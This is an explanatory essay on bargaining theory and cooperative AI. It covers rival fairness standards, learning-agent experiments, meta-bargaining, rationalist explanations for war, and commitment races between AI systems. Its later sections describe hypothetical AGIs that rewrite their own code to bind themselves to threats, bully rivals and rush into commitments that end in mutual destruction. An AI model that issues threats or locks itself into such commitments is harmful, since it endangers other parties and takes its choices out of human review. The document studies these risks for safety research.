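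$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

Baumann (2022) explains in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto-optimal. It must be symmetric, so that if the parties swap positions, they also swap payoffs. It must not depend on the scale on which a party records its payoffs. And if some deals that the rule did not pick become unavailable, the rule must still pick the same deal, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

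Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of axioms. Let $u_1^*$ and $u_2^*$ be the most that each party could get from any acceptable deal. Their solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where

$$\frac{u_1-d_1}{u_2-d_2}=\frac{u_1^*-d_1}{u_2^*-d_2}$$

Under one fairness standard, a party that could at best gain twice as much as the other gains twice as much in the deal. This standard replaces the independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which roughly means that a party must not end up with less when its opportunities improve.

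Under the Nash solution, a system can end up worse off even when its options improve. Suppose two systems can reach payoffs of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or any mixture of these, and get nothing without a deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick (75, 75). Then a new technology makes (100, 70) possible as well. For any payoff to the first system, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so the second system loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (76.9, 76.9), so both gain.

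The egalitarian solution is the Pareto-optimal deal with the largest minimum gain, $\min\{u_1-d_1,\;u_2-d_2\}$. It satisfies both of the conditions that divide the other two rules, but it depends on the scale of the payoffs. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum $u_1+u_2$. It depends on the scale too, and it ignores the disagreement outcome altogether, so it can leave a party with less than it would get by walking away. Baumann notes that economists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution for that reason, though it has other arguments in its favour. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare the four rules, all of which are Pareto-optimal and impartial between the parties:

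| Solution | Deal it picks | Independent of payoff scale | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to each party's best possible gain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Largest minimum gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of payoffs | No | Yes | No |

The choice of scale can decide who gets the resource. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units and each records one point per unit. All four rules allow an even split. If the first system's developer then starts recording two points per unit, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give each system 50 units. The egalitarian solution gives the first system only 33.3 units, because that is where the two scores are equal, and the utilitarian solution gives it all 100. The egalitarian and utilitarian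 rules therefore give each developer a reason to argue for a favourable exchange rate between the two scores.

### Two fair demands that add up to 116.7

Now suppose the second system can use at most 50 of the 100 units, perhaps because it has less hardware. Each system gets one point for every unit it can use, and both get nothing if the talks fail. The Pareto frontier runs from (50, 50) to (100, 0).

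On this frontier, the product of gains is $u_1(100-u_1)$, which is largest when $u_1=50$, so the Nash solution is (50, 50). The egalitarian solution is also (50, 50). The best possible payoffs are 100 and 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first system twice as much as the second, or about (66.7, 33.3). The utilitarian solution is not unique, since the payoffs add up to 100 at every point on the frontier.

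If each system holds to the standard that favours it, the first demands 66.7 and the second demands 50. The total is 116.7, so they fight and get nothing.

Both systems can defend their demands. The second could argue that an even split would obviously be fair without the hardware limit, and that the limit should make no difference because it only removes deals in which the second system would get more than half, which it isn't asking for. The first could reply that an even split gives the second system everything it could use, while the first gets only half of what it could use. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each would get two thirds of its maximum. Both arguments are logically sound, but they rest on different axioms, and more intelligence would not obviously lead the systems to choose the same ones.

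Different standards do not always cause conflict. If the first system accepted the Nash solution and the second accepted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would ask for 50 and 33.3 units, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. Conflict becomes a risk when each system is more convinced by the standard that favours it, which seems likely if developers choose the standard with their own interests in mind.

### Why symmetric games are easier

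Suppose the players in the concert game, Bach or Stravinsky, get 3 and 2 if they both choose Bach, 2 and 3 if they both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. This game is symmetric because whenever the players can reach a pair of payoffs, they can also reach that pair reversed.

The players could toss a fair coin that both can see and go to whichever concert it selects. Each would then have an expected payoff of 2.5, which is an equal split of the highest available total. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard recommends the toss. Players who disagree about what fairness means can therefore still agree to it.

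However, both players must use the same coin flip. If each player randomises privately, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each choosing its favourite concert 60% of the time. They then attend the same concert only 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2, which is less than either would get by giving in.

Now change the payoffs to make the game asymmetric:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
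|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian solution is Bach, with a total of 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian solution is Stravinsky, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash solution is a fair coin toss between the two concerts, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of these averages is 4.5, compared with 4 at either concert. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same coin toss, since the first player's best payoff is twice the second's and the toss keeps that ratio. But a utilitarian would object that the toss lowers the total, and an egalitarian would object that it leaves the second player with less than 2.

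Standards of fairness can still rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two efficient equilibria, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial standard would favor it. If the players swapped positions, they would get (11, 1), and both do better than that under (15, 10). A developer who insisted on (1, 11) could therefore hardly claim to want a fair deal, whereas both sides can make that claim in the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2).

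### An experiment with small learning agents

AI systems might acquire different standards without anyone choosing them. Torges suggests that a system could pick up a habit of rejecting certain offers by imitating people, or because the habit worked well against the other agents in its training environment. He compares this to human upbringing. Henrich and colleagues (2005) found that in the take-it-or-leave-it Ultimatum Game, the average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48% of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Some evidence suggests that people from different cultures cooperate less with each other, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could produce the same result.

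In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks that learned by trial and error. The networks played four repeated games, two of which, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do well if they collect only coins of their own colour.

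The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), played many times. The other is a variant of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. Both players must step on the "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement coin". The players maximise their total payoff by always taking the Cooperation coin, but under a standard that also gives weight to equality, the player who gains less from it would sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

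The agents used two learning methods. With Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns next. LOLA agents are not given a standard of fairness, whereas the developer chooses one for agents that use approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent learns one policy that does well by that standard and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner appears to defect. Stastny and colleagues gave some amTFT agents the utilitarian standard and others an "inequity-averse" one, which subtracts a penalty when one player's recent rewards exceed the other's.

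The researchers then compared self-play, in which agents met partners they had trained with, with cross-play, in which agents met partners from separate training runs. A pair scored 0 if cooperation failed completely and 1 if it did as well as possible by at least one of the fairness standards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, the agents generally kept cooperating in cross-play. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when partners had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

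The LOLA agents show that this can happen by accident. In the concert game, some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and both outcomes were efficient. But when an agent from a Bach run was paired with one from a Stravinsky run, they failed to coordinate, even though both had been trained with the same algorithm on the same game. A common training method would therefore not be enough to make two developers' systems compatible.

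In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner with a different fairness standard for a defector and punished it. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 together, and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95. A utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse one scored 0.12 in one pair of roles, but 0.92 when they swapped. A plausible explanation is that in the low-scoring case each agent had the standard that favoured its own role. If so, swapping roles would resemble the version of the 100-unit example in which the demands add up to only 83.3.

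These results show one way cooperation can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. The rules of the concert game give nothing to two agents that always choose different concerts. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including ones in which agents with the utilitarian standard learned the egalitarian outcome. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, so sorting them by standard made little difference to how well they cooperated. Unlike modern language models, these agents also could not discuss their standards before playing.

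### Agents that can change standards

Stastny and colleagues proposed making agents "norm-adaptive", meaning that they can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. A norm, in their sense, specifies how the players should act, how to recognise a violation and how to punish it.

One version of tit-for-tat gives an agent a list of acceptable fairness standards, and the agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes its partner only for behaviour that looks like real defection. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

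Flexibility helped in the bargaining Coin Game too. The score of the pairing that had reached only 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent could use both standards, and to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent could. But flexibility sometimes lowered scores a little. A utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a flexible partner but 0.82 with another utilitarian, perhaps because the flexible agent spent some time on the wrong standard.

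But a flexible agent gives way to a rigid one. If one agent accepts either standard and the other accepts only the inequity-averse standard, they will get the inequity-averse outcome. The agents face the same choice as between the "Accept" and "Insist" programs, except that an agent that insists can now claim it is being fair.

Even two flexible agents can compete over how flexible to be. Suppose both accept either concert in the game above, and whenever they choose differently, each picks again at random. If both give the concerts equal chances, they match after two tries on average. If the first agent picks Bach 90% of the time while the second still gives equal chances, they still need only two tries on average, but they end up at Bach, which the first agent prefers, nine times out of ten. If the second agent responds by picking Stravinsky 90% of the time, they need between five and six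 tries on average, and neither has an advantage.

Better design cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose the first player has a policy that supports (4, 1) as an equilibrium, and the second has one that supports (2, 2). When these policies meet, the first player can get at most 2 per round. If it could get more, the first player in the (2, 2) equilibrium would gain by switching to the (4, 1) policy, so (2, 2) would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can get at most 1. The best they can do is therefore (2, 1), the same as if they attended each concert together a third of the time and missed each other the remaining third.

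A policy that did better than this against the other standard would give someone a reason to exploit it. Stastny and colleagues also show that the result can be much worse than this limit. Each player treats the other's standard as a deviation, so if both policies punish the first deviation forever, both players eventually get no more than their minimax payoffs.

A developer could build a system that accepts any efficient deal. Torges points out that such a system would be very easy to exploit, so developers probably wouldn't want it. But a system that refuses some deals can meet another system that accepts only the deals the first one refuses.

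### Bargaining over the standard

Perhaps the systems could agree on a fairness standard before dividing the resource. Economists have studied this as "meta-bargaining". Each party names a bargaining solution, and a fixed procedure turns the two choices into an outcome.

Van Damme (1986) analysed one procedure for parties that choose different bargaining solutions in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each party demands what its chosen solution would give it. The procedure then removes every deal that gives any party more than it demanded, and the parties apply their solutions to the remaining deals. They repeat this until a single deal can meet all their demands.

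In the 100-unit example, suppose the first system names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second names the Nash solution. The first system begins by demanding 66.7 and the second by demanding 50. The procedure then removes all deals worth more than 66.7 to the first system. This lowers its best possible payoff from 100 to 66.7, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives it 57.1. In later rounds it demands 53.3, then 51.6, approaching 50. The second system demands 50 every time, because removing those deals does not change the Nash solution. The first system would have done just as well by naming the Nash solution at the start.

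Van Damme proved more generally that, among solutions that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and independent of scale, and satisfy a condition about attitudes to risk, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached a similar result with a procedure that allows every bargaining solution and any number of parties. Baumann mentions further support from a model in which two parties take turns making offers. The outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient.

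The systems would have a good reason to adopt the Nash solution if every procedure selected it, but other procedures select other solutions. In 1988, Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is an equilibrium choice in this sense. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (Naeve-Steinweg, 2002) improves on Chun's version and reaches the same conclusion. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes another modification, which selects the egalitarian solution. In the 100-unit example, the first system would want Chun's procedure and the second would want van Damme's, and 16.7 units depend on the choice.

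One might prefer one procedure to another for its general properties, such as Pareto-optimality. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's original procedure can produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal. For example, if the first system names the Nash solution and the second names Kalai-Smorodinsky, they demand 50 and 33.3 units, and the procedure leaves 16.7 unused. But Naeve-Steinweg also repaired this flaw while keeping van Damme's conclusions, so it is not a lasting reason to prefer a different procedure.

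A compromise between the standards is also possible. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed a procedure that improves the disagreement outcome step by step until the parties reach the Pareto frontier. For instance, each step could guarantee each system the lower of the two amounts it would get under the rival proposals. In the 100-unit example, the systems would secure 50 and 33.3 in the first step. Both standards would then divide the remaining 16.7 equally, for a final split of about (58.3, 41.7). The second system would still do better under van Damme's procedure, and the first under Chun's.

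Asking which standard a society would find easiest to maintain does not help much either. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studied this question for agents who can break a social norm at some cost. The answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal division of the money, depending on what the model assumes about technology.

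Choosing a fairness standard is itself a bargaining problem, because the choice benefits one party more than another. So is choosing a procedure for selecting the standard. Torges describes this regress as "incompatibility problems all the way down". He considers the reply that reasonable agents could discuss which axioms make sense and settle on a standard both can live with. That might well work, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to do it. But Torges questions whether ordinary training would produce agents that reason this way, or would instead leave them with fixed preferences about the standard before the discussion began.

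The regress means that agreement is not guaranteed, but it could still be likely. The parties need to agree at only one level, and they may care less about a general rule than about a particular division. Suppose two developers choose a standard before either knows whose system will have the 50-unit limit, and both think the chances are equal. Under the Nash solution, each expects 50. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, each expects the average of 66.7 and 33.3, which is also 50. If they care only about the average, neither has reason to prefer one standard over the other. Both have a strong reason to pick the same one, because otherwise their demands will be incompatible half the time. Torges makes a similar argument for settling these questions early, while developers are still unsure which arrangement would favour them. A developer who already expects to have the larger system would still gain by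 holding out for Kalai-Smorodinsky.

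## Why an agent may risk a conflict that everyone would regret

Holding out for a better deal can look like a mistake. A fight destroys value, so there is nearly always some deal that both sides would have preferred, and intelligent agents should be able to see this before they start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the question of why wars happen anyway as the central puzzle about war.

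He imagines two states dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. In general, suppose the first state would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two states $c_1$ and $c_2$, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither likes to gamble, both prefer peace whenever the first state's share is between

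$$p-c_1 \quad\text{and}\quad p+c_2$$

The gap between these two limits equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If the prize can't be divided, there may be no available deal within that gap, but Fearon doubts that this explains many wars. States can usually add side payments or draw lots, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

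A choice is best ex ante if it was best given what the agent believed at the time, and best ex post if it was best given what happened. War is always wasteful ex post, because both sides would have been better off with the same final division and no fighting. But agents have to choose their demands before they know what will happen, and DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a demand can be worth the risk ex ante even if it ends in a conflict that nobody wanted.

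### When a higher demand is worth the risk

Suppose two AI systems must divide 100 units, and each demands either 40 or 60 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total 100 or less, each system gets what it demanded. Two demands of 40 therefore waste 20 units, while two demands of 60 give both systems nothing.

Let $q$ be the chance that the other system demands 40. A demand of 40 always succeeds, so it is worth 40. A demand of 60 is worth $60q$ on average, which is more than 40 if $q$ is above 2/3.

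Now suppose each system puts that chance at 75%. Demanding 60 is then worth 45 on average, so both systems demand 60 and both get nothing. Either would have done better by demanding 40, but neither miscalculated, and one clash does not prove that 75% was a bad estimate. Demanding an even split of 50 would not have looked better either, since it would also succeed only 75% of the time and be worth 37.5 on average.

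The threshold also depends on how bad a conflict would be. If conflict gives each system a payoff of $d$, demanding 60 is better when

$$q>\frac{40-d}{60-d}$$

The threshold falls to 1/2 if each system gets 20 from conflict, and rises to 7/8 if each loses 100. A more destructive conflict is therefore a stronger deterrent, but no finite loss raises the threshold to 1, so a sufficiently confident system would still demand 60.

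The threshold also depends on what happens to unclaimed units. If the systems split any remainder equally, as in the earlier game of Chicken, demanding 40 becomes more attractive and the threshold with $d=0$ rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Two systems with estimates of 75% would then both demand 40 and get 50 each.

### Facts that the other side cannot see

A system may be unsure what another will demand because it doesn't know some fact about the other, such as how much the other would lose in a conflict. Economists call this private information. Suppose three quarters of all systems would lose 100 in a conflict and the rest would lose nothing. Each system knows these proportions but not which kind it is facing. Under the original rules, the vulnerable systems demand 40 and the others demand 60. Every system then correctly estimates a 75% chance that the other will demand 40, but one random pair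 in sixteen still consists of two systems that demand 60.

Fearon finds the same trade-off between risk and reward in a model where one state seizes territory and the other either accepts the loss or fights. If the first state knows exactly how much the second will tolerate, it takes that much and there is no war. If it doesn't know, taking more territory gains it more if the second state accepts the loss, but also makes war more likely. Under broad conditions, a state that isn't too afraid of war does best by accepting some risk of it.

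The first state learns nothing by asking the other whether it would fight, because a state that would give in has every reason to claim that it would fight. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such warnings, since they knew Russia had an incentive to give them even if it was bluffing. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a less determined state would hesitate to do it, but it can also make war more likely.

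States may also disagree about who would win. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in assuming that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so a disagreement between them must come from private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses than Russia had about Japan. States have good reason to keep such knowledge secret, because an enemy that learns their plans can prepare for them.

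### The limits of bargaining procedures

A better negotiating procedure might seem to solve this by giving both sides a reason to be honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is generally impossible in a simple case. A seller and a buyer are negotiating over one object. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's valuation. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no procedure can meet all of these conditions without an outside subsidy:

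- Both sides do best by reporting their valuations honestly if they expect the other to be honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The result covers every set of bargaining rules, including those that allow bluffing. A mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game by asking both sides for their valuations and then carrying out the strategies they would have used. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

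When the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. In one such procedure, both sides name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, although a sale would have gained them 0.2 in total. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the traders lose only about 16% of the total possible benefit. The losses could be far worse if failing to agree meant war instead of the seller keeping the object.

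Efficient trade can also be possible when the theorem's assumptions are changed. If the seller's valuation can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes this assumption and shows that efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

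### Disclosing facts on conditions

AI systems might avoid the problem by proving facts about themselves instead of just reporting them. In many economic models, everyone who can prove such facts does so, because the other side assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent. But *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which this fails. A country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors confirm its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the rival could then attack. The country therefore keeps them out, and the rival, thinking the army is probably weak, makes an offer so low that the strong country chooses to fight.

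DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a conditional commitment that covers disclosure as well as action. Each party submits a device that checks the other parties' devices. If they all belong to the agreed set, the device reveals its owner's private information and carries out its owner's part of the deal. If one party submits a device outside the set, the other devices reveal nothing to that party and punish it. In the war example, the country would admit the inspectors only if the other side had bound itself not to attack the weak point.

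They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which each party, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get while being punished. These include efficient outcomes that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out when parties can lie about their valuations. The theorem doesn't apply here because the devices act only on information that the parties have verified.

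The result describes an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities. It also assumes the parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible fact is, and that they submit devices from an agreed set. Many such sets would form an equilibrium, as with Tennenholtz's programs, and the parties still have to settle on one.

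### When only the other's choice is unknown

Suppose two systems would lose nothing in a conflict and have proved this to each other, along with every other relevant fact. Each still has to guess whether the other will demand 40 or 60, and the threshold for demanding 60 is still 2/3. If each thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will demand 40, both demand 60 and they clash as before.

Disclosing facts does not settle an agent's uncertainty about another system's strategy, because the other system is still choosing that strategy, and its choice may depend on what it expects its counterpart to do. DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard economic model of private information, does not capture this kind of uncertainty. In that model, an agent may not know the other's private information, but it responds optimally to what the other would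 actually do in each case.

In Fearon's model of territorial seizure, complete information prevents war only because the second state sees how much the first has taken before it responds. Systems that commit at the same time can't see each other's commitments before making their own. One of them could wait and read the other's program first, but it may get a worse deal by waiting.

Agreeing on the facts also does not determine which deal to choose. Two systems that agree on their chances of winning a fight could divide the resource in proportion to those chances instead of fighting. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* calls this a "mock fight". Both systems would prefer it to a real fight. But if both would lose enough by fighting, one system can point out that a deal giving it nearly everything would also leave both better off than a real fight.

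The example with two estimates of 75% requires that neither system know the other's beliefs. If the first knew that the second held this estimate and would act on it, the first would expect a demand of 60 and ask for only 40. The second could reason in the same way, and then both would ask for 40. But if each foresaw that, each would ask for 60 again. Neither system can work out where this reasoning will stop just from knowing that the other is rational.

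### Would rational agents learn to predict each other?

One objection is that capable systems would not hold such inaccurate beliefs for long. Two demands of 60 are not a Nash equilibrium when conflict leaves both systems with nothing, because either system would gain by demanding 40 instead. If well-informed rational agents always reached an equilibrium in which each picks one option for certain, they would never clash in this game.

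*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives this objection some mathematical support. In its model, players repeat a game indefinitely and use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about one another's strategies. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the actual strategies, they eventually predict the course of play accurately and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs are compatible if, for example, each player initially gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small.

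That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes an example based on John Nachbar's criticism of the theorem. Two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. One wants the choices to match, and the other wants them to differ. Each believes that the other picks heads with some fixed but unknown probability. One option almost always looks at least slightly better given a player's current estimate, so the player chooses it with certainty, then switches when the estimate comes to favour the other option. Neither player is randomising at a fixed rate, so each has assigned zero probability to the other's true strategy.

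Foster and Young prove a stronger result for games of this kind when players do not know each other's exact payoffs. At least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. If one player foresaw that the other would choose heads, its response would give the other a reason to choose tails. Only random choices would be stable, but a rational player randomises only if both options seem equally good, and the chance of that is zero when the payoffs could be any number within a range.

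I would not apply this theorem directly to the 40/60 game, which has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. Players who meet often could settle into one of them and predict each other well. A more serious problem for the objection is that Kalai and Lehrer's result concerns the long run of a repeated game, and two AI systems might face a decisive bargain only once.

They could still study each other's past behaviour, but DiGiovanni argues that several different predictions would fit the record. Suppose Alice is trying to predict Bob. Bob's earlier choices depended on what he believed about other agents at the time, and he has probably changed those beliefs since. The stakes may also have been much lower then, or an outside authority may have been there to enforce agreements. It is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from such cases to this one.

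DiGiovanni draws on older criticism of Nash equilibrium from within game theory. David Pearce wrote in 1984 that a player can work out another's choice by imagining itself in the other's position only if just one choice is rational. In the 40/60 game, either demand is rational given suitable beliefs. Pearce was particularly interested in situations without precedent, such as a nuclear war between superpowers. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in 1996 that an agent should treat other people's actions like any other uncertain facts and choose what is best given its beliefs about them. Following this approach, DiGiovanni suggests asking what AI systems would plausibly believe about each other, instead of assuming that those beliefs are correct.

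He expects aggressive demands to be the exception, since more agents will accept a fair demand. He does not claim that clashes are inevitable, or that a rational agent must risk them. Past behaviour should also be some guide, though not a conclusive one. If a system had always insisted on 50 units, others would have good reason not to demand 60. A record of giving way in small disputes is more dangerous, because it could push another system's estimate above the two-thirds threshold. That record may also be a poor guide to a large dispute, since a system that gives up a few units to save time may not do so when far more is at stake.

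## Commitment races

In the 40/60 game, each system had to guess what the other would demand. A system can avoid guessing by visibly binding itself to a demand first and letting the other adjust. But both systems can do this, so each has a reason to commit before the other does, and the result is a commitment race.

People had discussed versions of this problem since at least 2009, and Kokotajlo gave a general account of it in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He described his claims as strong, vague and "weakly held", but added in 2020 that he thought the problem was one of the most important things to think about.

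### Why each agent wants to commit first

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, which he defines as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent does not care how its options came about. If a threat leaves it with two bad options, it takes the less bad one and does not hold the threat against whoever made it.

He concludes that these agents are "cowards", because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave them worse off, and also "bullies", because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

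Reputation usually limits this behaviour. Even a consequentialist child would refuse to hand over lunch money if paying once would invite more bullying. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes may sometimes be so high, or reputation so unimportant, that reputation does not prevent it. Repeated interaction does not always help either, because the folk theorem shows that a repeated game can have many equilibria, and the agent that commits first may be able to impose the one it prefers.

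Among agents like these, committing first is very valuable. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Potential victims of threats also have a reason to commit early, since threatening someone who is already unable to give in is pointless.

Stopping to think gives an agent's rivals time to commit first, so the agent will commit earlier than it otherwise would, and with less understanding of the situation. If two agents do this without knowing about each other's commitments, they can lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

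The argument depends heavily on the claim that agents give in to threats. If most agents resisted even when doing so left them worse off, an early threat would often just start a conflict, and agents would have much less to gain by threatening early.

### What "first" means

In a commitment race, committing first matters only if the other system learns of the commitment before making its own. Suppose one system locks in its demand on Monday and a second system locks in its own on Wednesday, but the second does not hear about the first's demand until Friday. The first system's commitment had no effect on the second's choice, so the result is the same as if they had committed at the same moment.

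A system can also win by committing later than the other. If the second system works out on Wednesday that the first will demand 60 on Friday, it may settle for 40 immediately, so the first system has influenced its choice before acting. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others on its own timeline and responding to the commitments it has learned about so far.

Knowing more can therefore be a disadvantage. If an agent can predict that its rival will stick to a demand, and it always chooses the best response, it will give in, even to a rival that knows nothing about it. Just thinking about what the rival is likely to do can have the same effect, because it gives the agent a rough idea of what the rival has committed to.

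One reader of Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) objected that two computer programs cannot race in this sense, because each program's code determines its output and so neither decides first. Soto replied that the programs do not know these outputs in advance. While still working them out, each may believe that its choice affects the other's, perhaps because the other is simulating it. A program can then go first in "logical time" by settling its choice after less thought. This helps only if the other program can predict the choice better than chance, and another reader pointed out that an agent can make simulating it require a great deal of computation.

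### Two systems that punish bullying

Agents can end up in a disastrous conflict without intending to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

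In the earlier example, where one system can use only 50 of the 100 units, the larger system's demand for 66.7 looks like bullying by the Nash standard, and the smaller system's demand for 50 looks like bullying by the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard. These incompatible demands left both systems with nothing. If the systems have also bound themselves to punish each other, both could end up much worse off than that.

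Kokotajlo argues that capable systems might make such a foolish commitment even though people can already see the danger. The systems would weigh the benefit of more thought against the risk of being too late, and that risk would push them to commit too soon. They might therefore be less wise than people in some relevant respect when they commit. Even if they were wiser, they could make mistakes that nobody had anticipated.

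Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo responds that people are bad at making binding commitments, whereas an AGI could make them by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she could not make herself carry out the threat.

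Kokotajlo adds that some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against than any person, and may care less about reputation if they do not expect to deal with many other powerful agents. And people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, particularly where no authority can stop them. These are reasons to doubt that human experience will apply to AI systems, though they do not show that conflict would be common.

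He is less sure how to answer the objection that an AGI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other "act now before it's too late" arguments, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm. He hopes the objection is right but would not count on it.

### Locking in 60% before the other side can check

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler case in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each hand the negotiation to a successor that must demand 60% of a resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before seeing the other's commitment. The demands then add up to 120% of the resource.

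Some invented numbers show why they might rush. Suppose the talks last ten hours and verification takes one hour. A system that sees the other's commitment in time settles for 40 units. If the first system thinks the second will lock in its demand at some random moment during the ten hours, its options are worth the following on average:

| First system's plan | Chance it gets 60 | Chance it gets 40 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
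|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in at the start | 90% | 0% | 10% | 54 |
| Lock in after five hours | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40 |
| Wait and accept 40 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40 |

The first system should therefore lock in its demand immediately. But if the second system reasons the same way, both lock in their demands and get nothing.

Neither system is certain to rush, because a system that expected the other to lock in immediately would do better to wait. Locking in at the start is better than waiting only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will not lock in during the first hour, which is the same threshold as in the 40/60 game.

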